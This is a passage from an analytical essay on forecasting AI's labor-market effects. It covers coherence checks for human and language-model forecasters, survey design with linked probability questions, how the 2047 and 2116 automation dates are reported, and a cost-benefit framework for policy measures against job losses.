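Measuring coherence on other subjects instead would not help much. When Collins and colleagues weighted the students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved only slightly, and almost all of the improvement came from the spaced version.

### Whether coherent people forecast better

Early studies found no consistent link between a person's coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues think these studies were too small and measured coherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel out. More recent evidence mostly supports a link. Superforecasters, for example, do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence.

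*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire called the Coherence Forecasting Scale. It tests whether people understand, for instance, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and that an event cannot become less likely when the deadline moves later. In three forecasting tournaments, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts. The scale predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured.

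Ho and Budescu (2020) found a correlation of −0.41 between coherence and forecasting error among 243 users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, so coherence accounted for about 17% of the differences in accuracy. That is a lot for a short questionnaire. People's scores on it were only moderately stable, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.76 between tests a week apart.

An AI survey could easily include the scale and check whether high scorers give different dates. If their dates for tasks and occupations were much closer together than other respondents' dates, careless probability judgment would be a more plausible cause of the gap. But a high score would not make a person's date for full automation right, because a person can coherently give every AI milestone a 0% chance in every year, or a 100% chance by next year.

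### Consistency checks for AI forecasters

Forecasts about 2050 also cannot be scored for decades. Computer scientists face a similar wait when they test language models as forecasters, so some use consistency as a proxy for accuracy until the outcomes are known.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Daniel Paleka and colleagues, automates the process. A language model takes questions from forecasting sites or news articles and writes linked ones, such as a question's opposite, a paraphrase, or "will both P and Q happen?". In a second request, a model checks the links and rejects faulty ones. The forecasting model then answers each question separately, and a program checks the answers against ten rules.

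To compare violations of different rules, the researchers treat the model's probabilities as prices in a small market and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

When two probabilities should total 100%, forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but they give a profit of 0.057 because errors near 0% and 100% are more serious. For the 2047 forecasts of 50% for tasks and 17% for occupations, the same method gives 0.13, or 13 times the threshold.

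Models from 2024 often failed. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded the threshold on 58% of the pairs of opposites from forecasting sites. The next table gives the correlation between models' violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent models were less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of P × chance of Q given P = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
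| "P and Q" fits the chances of P and of Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event is no likelier than what it entails | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Results on the consistency check for conditional forecasts correlated most strongly with accuracy, perhaps because the check is hard to pass without a clear idea of how two events are connected. This is encouraging because surveys about AI and the economy depend on conditional forecasts. But the researchers tested few models, and some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

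Paleka and colleagues used the trader's prices to correct a model's forecasts. The corrected forecasts were more consistent with the rules used in the correction, but they were not reliably more consistent with other rules or more accurate about real outcomes. This result is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a better total score across the linked questions but not a better score on the original question.

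Improving accuracy seems to improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast more accurately reduced its arbitrage violations by 15%. Violations of the rule that an event cannot be more likely than what it entails fell by 67%, but the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite became less consistent with each other.

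Yuan and colleagues found a way to improve both in 2026. They generated linked questions for a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then trained a smaller model to read the forecaster's answers and reasons together and revise the probabilities. They tested it on 1,587 questions about future events and compared it with other methods:

| Method | Change in Brier penalty | Change in violations of the ordering rule |
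|---|---|---|
| Revision by a trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Revision by an untrained model | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. When the researchers hid the reasons from the trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from projection. The reasons evidently help the model determine which of two conflicting numbers is more reliable. Surveys of people should therefore collect reasons as well as numbers, though nobody has shown the same gain with human forecasters.

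### Linked questions for a survey on AI and labor

A survey could apply these lessons by asking the same person for six probabilities. The answers in the table are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Will machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2040? | 40% |
| 2. Could machines fully automate every occupation by 2040? | 30% |
| 3. Will fewer than half of US adults have a job in 2050? | 10% |
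| 4. If machines can do every task by 2040, will fewer than half have a job in 2050? | 50% |
| 5. If they cannot, will fewer than half have a job in 2050? | 5% |
| 6. Will machines be able to do every task by 2040 *and* fewer than half have a job in 2050? | 15% |

This person breaks the ordering rule by ten points if they accept that doing every task means doing every occupation. Their answer to question 6 is also higher than their answer to question 3, which is impossible, and lower than the 20% that questions 1 and 4 imply (0.4 × 50%). Under the mixture rule, the overall chance in question 3 should be 23% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%), but they answered 10%. The mixture rule holds exactly here because the answers are probabilities of a definite event. Economists' median growth forecasts could not be tested this precisely.

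The same pattern works for growth or wages. It would also help to ask forecasters whether employers will use machines for most work by 2045 if the machines can do every task by 2040, because the response would help explain their other answers. Someone who expects few job losses may doubt that employers will use the machines, or may expect people to find other work.

Each person has to answer all six questions, under the same assumptions about wars and disruptions to science. The survey should randomize whether the AI or the jobs questions come first, and whether linked questions are adjacent or far apart. Spacing linked questions gives better evidence of what people believe, while placing them together tests whether people can see the connection. Filbry and colleagues make the same comparison with language models, asking linked questions in separate chats and then together in one chat. In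 a monthly panel, half the members could answer questions 1 and 2 in one month and the other four questions in the next.

The survey should also repeat one question, because people rarely give the same probability twice. If answers to identical questions typically differ by five points, a five-point violation of the mixture rule is weak evidence of incoherence. Repeating a question matters most in the spaced version, since people may learn something new between sessions.

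The survey should record all of people's first answers and their reasons before showing anyone their inconsistencies. It should then ask whether machines that can do every task could still be unable to do some occupation, so that it does not "correct" people who reject the rule. Next, it would invite all respondents to review their answers, but show only a random half which of their answers clash. The economists' survey asked people with flagged answers to review them but had no such comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of the flags from the effect of reviewing answers again.

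The researchers should show respondents where their answers conflict without suggesting corrected numbers, which many would simply accept. The researchers should also let respondents keep their answers and explain why, and publish the first and revised answers side by side.

Prompted revision may only teach people to adjust the answers in front of them until they are consistent. The person in the table could satisfy the mixture rule by raising question 3 to 23% or lowering question 4 to 17.5%, and might choose whichever takes less effort. To test whether revision does more, the researchers could add linked questions that resolve within a year or two, then compare the accuracy of people who saw their clashes with that of people who did not. They could also return a month later with new questions about, say, 2045 and wages, without mentioning consistency. If the people who saw their clashes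 are no more consistent on the new questions than the others, they probably learned little more than how to reconcile their original answers.

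## Using inconsistent forecasts in policy

Better surveys would take a year or more to design and run, and governments have to decide before then whether to prepare for job losses. They will rely on published forecasts, usually through other people's summaries, so it matters which numbers those summaries include.

### Which date reaches the reader

The abstract of the 2023 survey gives both of its forecast dates, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Karger and colleagues' survey of economists, published as a working paper by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives only 2047 in its review of earlier surveys. The review mentions substantial disagreement across respondents, but readers will take this to mean that researchers differ, not that a second question gave a date 69 years later. The omission is odd because the paper is about jobs and the later date is the one for occupations.

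Some news outlets did better. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives the early date in its headline and the later one in its text. But it wrongly explains the gap as a lag between "technical feasibility and societal transformation", since both questions were about feasibility. Catacora (2024), *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs*, put 2116 in the headline for the same survey, so people who read only headlines could come away with either date.

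The Independent reported both figures from the 2016 survey, 45 years for all tasks and 120 years for all jobs. It also reported that 10% of the experts expected HLMI within nine years, but the pooled forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within that time. The experts' forecasts could pool to 10% even if none of them expected HLMI that soon.

Policy reports can be just as selective with the economists' survey. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts opinion into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, the "patient" expect slow change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes. Tawil cites the economists' view that AI will improve a lot by 2030 without dramatically changing the economy as support for the patient camp.

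That is a fair summary of their overall forecasts, but it leaves out what they expect if AI progress is rapid. In that case, their pooled forecasts give about a 14% chance that labor force participation will be below 45% in 2050. They also give rapid progress a 14% chance, so the chance of both is about 2%. At today's population, a fall from 62% to 45% would mean about 46 million fewer people in the labor force. A government that agreed with the patient camp would still want to know about a 2% risk of a fall that large.

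Other official documents avoid dates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that the effect on labor markets will depend largely on how quickly AI improves, and that slower progress would give policymakers more time. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures without estimating how likely each one is. It advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, because AI could transform society well before anyone builds AGI.

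The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributes much of the uncertainty in economic forecasts to the unknown pace of AI progress. But the economists in the 2026 survey disagreed much more about AI's effects than about its pace. Officials who wait for AI's abilities to become clear may still not know what its economic effects will be.

### One decision under two dates

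Suppose a government decides each year whether to pay for measures against mass job losses. Assume that the losses come when machines reach the survey milestone, and that the chance of this is the same every year from 2026. An even chance by 2047 then means a chance of about 3.2% a year, and an even chance by 2116 means about 0.8%. The yearly risk is only about four times as high with the earlier date, even though the dates are 69 years apart.

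The constant risk is a simplification, but it is close to the survey's published forecast for occupations. It gives a 10% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2055, while the survey gives the same chances by 2037 and 2051.

A measure is worth funding this year if

yearly cost < yearly chance of job losses × share of the damage it prevents × $1 trillion.

The table applies this rule to four measures. The costs and benefits are invented, except the cost of the basic income, which is $12,000 a year for each of 270 million adults.

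| Measure | Cost per year | Damage prevented | Worth per year if 2047 | Worth per year if 2116 | Fund it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI use and layoffs | $0.2 billion | 5% | $1.6 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes, for either date |
| Faster unemployment offices and wage insurance pilots | $1 billion | 20% | $6.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes, for either date |
| Permanent capacity to retrain millions of people | $5 billion | 30% | $9.7 billion | $2.3 billion | Only for 2047 |
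| Basic income for every adult | $3,240 billion | 100% | $32 billion | $7.7 billion | No, for either date |

Only the decision about retraining depends on the forecast date. Data collection is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the risk is small. A basic income is far too expensive as insurance against job losses that may be decades away, although a government might want one for other reasons, or once the losses have begun.

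A government that considers the two dates equally credible should average the yearly risks, which gives 2.0%. At that risk, retraining capacity is worth $6.0 billion a year, so the government should fund it. If the government averaged the dates instead, it would plan for about 2081 and put the yearly risk at 1.3%. It would then value retraining capacity at $3.8 billion a year and decide to wait. Averaging the dates is a mistake because it hides the substantial chance of early job losses.

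The assumption that job losses come with the milestone matters as much as the milestone's date. If employers took ten years to replace people after machines became able to do every task, there would be no mass losses before 2036, and retraining could wait whichever date is used. But large losses could begin long before machines can do every task, which would be a reason to act sooner.

Measures that start automatically depend less on forecasts. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 US states and can respond to many kinds of shock. Such a program pays out more when more people lose their jobs, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. The government still has to make sure beforehand that its offices could handle the claims.

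Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one, would help workers in the years before full automation but would do little for them after it. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* reports that a US wage insurance program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade raised their chance of employment by an estimated 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself. But those workers could find other jobs. If employers used machines that did every job better and more cheaply than people, there would be few new wages to top up.

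### What economists would support

Karger and colleagues asked their respondents whether the United States should adopt each of six policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported a retraining program that would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for training and relocation. A universal basic income of $1,000 a month had 37.4% support, and a job guarantee that would offer every adult a government-backed job paying at least $15 an hour had 13.7%.

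The question didn't specify an AI scenario, so these figures don't show what economists would support if AI progress were rapid. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance, the economists' average, and thinks a job guarantee would be very useful in that case but harmful otherwise. This economist should support the guarantee only if its benefit under rapid progress is more than six times its harm otherwise (0.86 / 0.14). An economist could therefore reasonably answer no and still want a job guarantee if progress proved rapid. Support for retraining may depend just as much on the scenario, since several economists wrote that rapid job losses could overwhelm such programs.

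The economists did predict the policies' effects both overall and under rapid progress. The table gives their median predictions for 2030, in percentage points.

| Policy | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid progress | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal basic income | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
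| Large federal AI research program | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job guarantee | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

Economists expect participation in 2030 to be 2.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. They expect a job guarantee, the policy they liked least, to raise participation the most, offsetting nearly all of that difference. They expect retraining to offset a little less than half.

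These views are consistent, because a job guarantee brings people into the labor force whether or not their work is useful, and a high participation rate is not the only goal of policy. The economists favored more generous unemployment insurance (62.3%), although they expected it to have no effect on either measure. But the 13.7% is not evidence of what the economists think about job guarantees under rapid AI progress, because nobody asked them about that case.

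The general public supported a job guarantee far more than the economists did, with 57.1% in favor. Different expectations about AI can hardly explain the 43-point gap, because the public thought rapid progress only slightly more likely.

A better survey would ask about support separately for each scenario. It could also ask about laws that take effect only if things go badly, for example if participation falls below 60%. The economists expect rapid progress to push participation just below that level by 2030, but the Covid-19 pandemic alone pushed it down to 60.1% in April 2020, almost low enough to start a program meant for AI job losses. The trigger would work better if it required the fall to last a year, or if it also depended on data about AI use.

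### Whether governments should use these forecasts at all

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that the 2023 survey wrongly treated AI researchers as having special insight into the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked mostly about worries, benefits and responsibilities. When researchers named their biggest worry, 7% mentioned jobs and 3% existential risk, and no single worry came up in more than 11% of answers.

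Such answers can help a government decide what to protect. For example, a large majority of the researchers worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others, which is relevant to deciding whom a jobs program should serve. The critique is also right that a single headline date leaves out a lot, including how sharply researchers disagree about full automation.

But a finance ministry can't tell from people's worries when to spend money, and it is hard to ask about AI policy without asking for forecasts. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, which is a forecast with no date and no definition of AGI. Their results also depend on wording. A researcher can give human extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, so the 3% figure does not show that few researchers take extinction seriously.

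The main argument for using imperfect forecasts is that every budget already implies a forecast. In the worked example, a government that refuses to fund retraining is acting as if the yearly chance of mass job losses were below 1.7% ($5 billion divided by the $300 billion of damage that retraining would prevent). Writing that number down lets other people challenge it.

A published survey date can carry more authority than it deserves. An official who wants to delay can accurately cite 2116, while one who wants a bigger budget can accurately cite 2047 from the same survey. An honest guess might mislead fewer people than either date alone. This seems a good reason to publish the dates together rather than ignore both, so that anyone who prefers one has to say why.

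Tawil would rather prepare for a range of outcomes. He recommends better data and pilots of wage insurance and training, which he thinks make sense whichever camp is right, and wants researchers to agree in advance on thresholds for stronger action. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* similarly recommends monitoring AI's effects and helping society adapt. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also starts with measurement and the capacity to analyze the data and deliver help. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments respond to AI, but these proposals match those of people without such an interest.

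With this approach, a government can't work out how much to spend on each possible future. Tawil calls his proposals deliberately modest. They would be suitable if the patient are right, but if the alarmed are right, pilots would reach only a small fraction of the people who needed help. The thresholds help only if programs can grow quickly, and retraining programs may not be able to. Tawil notes that the benefits of an important past US program faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete.

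Planners who start without probabilities also tend to introduce them later. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, it kept three, all with advanced AI, reasoning that the question was how the health system would use such AI, not whether it would exist. That choice is sensible for a stress test, which should use hard cases. But basing a budget on those three scenarios would amount to giving slow AI progress no chance, whereas the economists gave their own version of slow progress a 39% chance.

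The best approach is probably to fund the cheap measures now and use explicit probabilities to decide on the expensive ones. Scenarios help identify what could go wrong, but deciding whether to spend $5 billion a year on retraining capacity or on something else requires some estimate of how likely the job losses are.

### Rules for quoting the forecasts

Most of the mistakes above are easy to avoid.

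1. Quote the definition with the date. "AI will match humans by 2047" leaves out that this was an even chance, that it referred to every task, and that it concerned what machines could do and not what employers would use them for.

2. Report all the wordings. A fair sentence would be: "In 2023, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but others in the same survey gave 2116 for every occupation." If there is room, it should add that the 2047 date is itself a compromise between two question formats.

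3. Prefer conditional forecasts, because readers can combine them with their own view of AI. Weighting the economists' median forecasts for participation in 2050 by their average odds gives about 57.6%. Someone who has since come to think that rapid progress has a 50% chance, moderate progress 40% and slow progress 10% can redo the sum and get 56.2%, or about 3.6 million fewer people in the labor force. The overall forecast alone would not let them do this.

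4. Never join a capability date from one survey to an economic forecast from another without stating the model that connects them. "Machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, and even then economists expect growth of only 3.5%" sounds well sourced. But the economists' forecast was for AI that surpasses people at most work, not all of it. A writer who wants to combine the two has to add an assumption, for example that the machines will cost almost as much as the people they replace, so that readers can decide whether they believe it.
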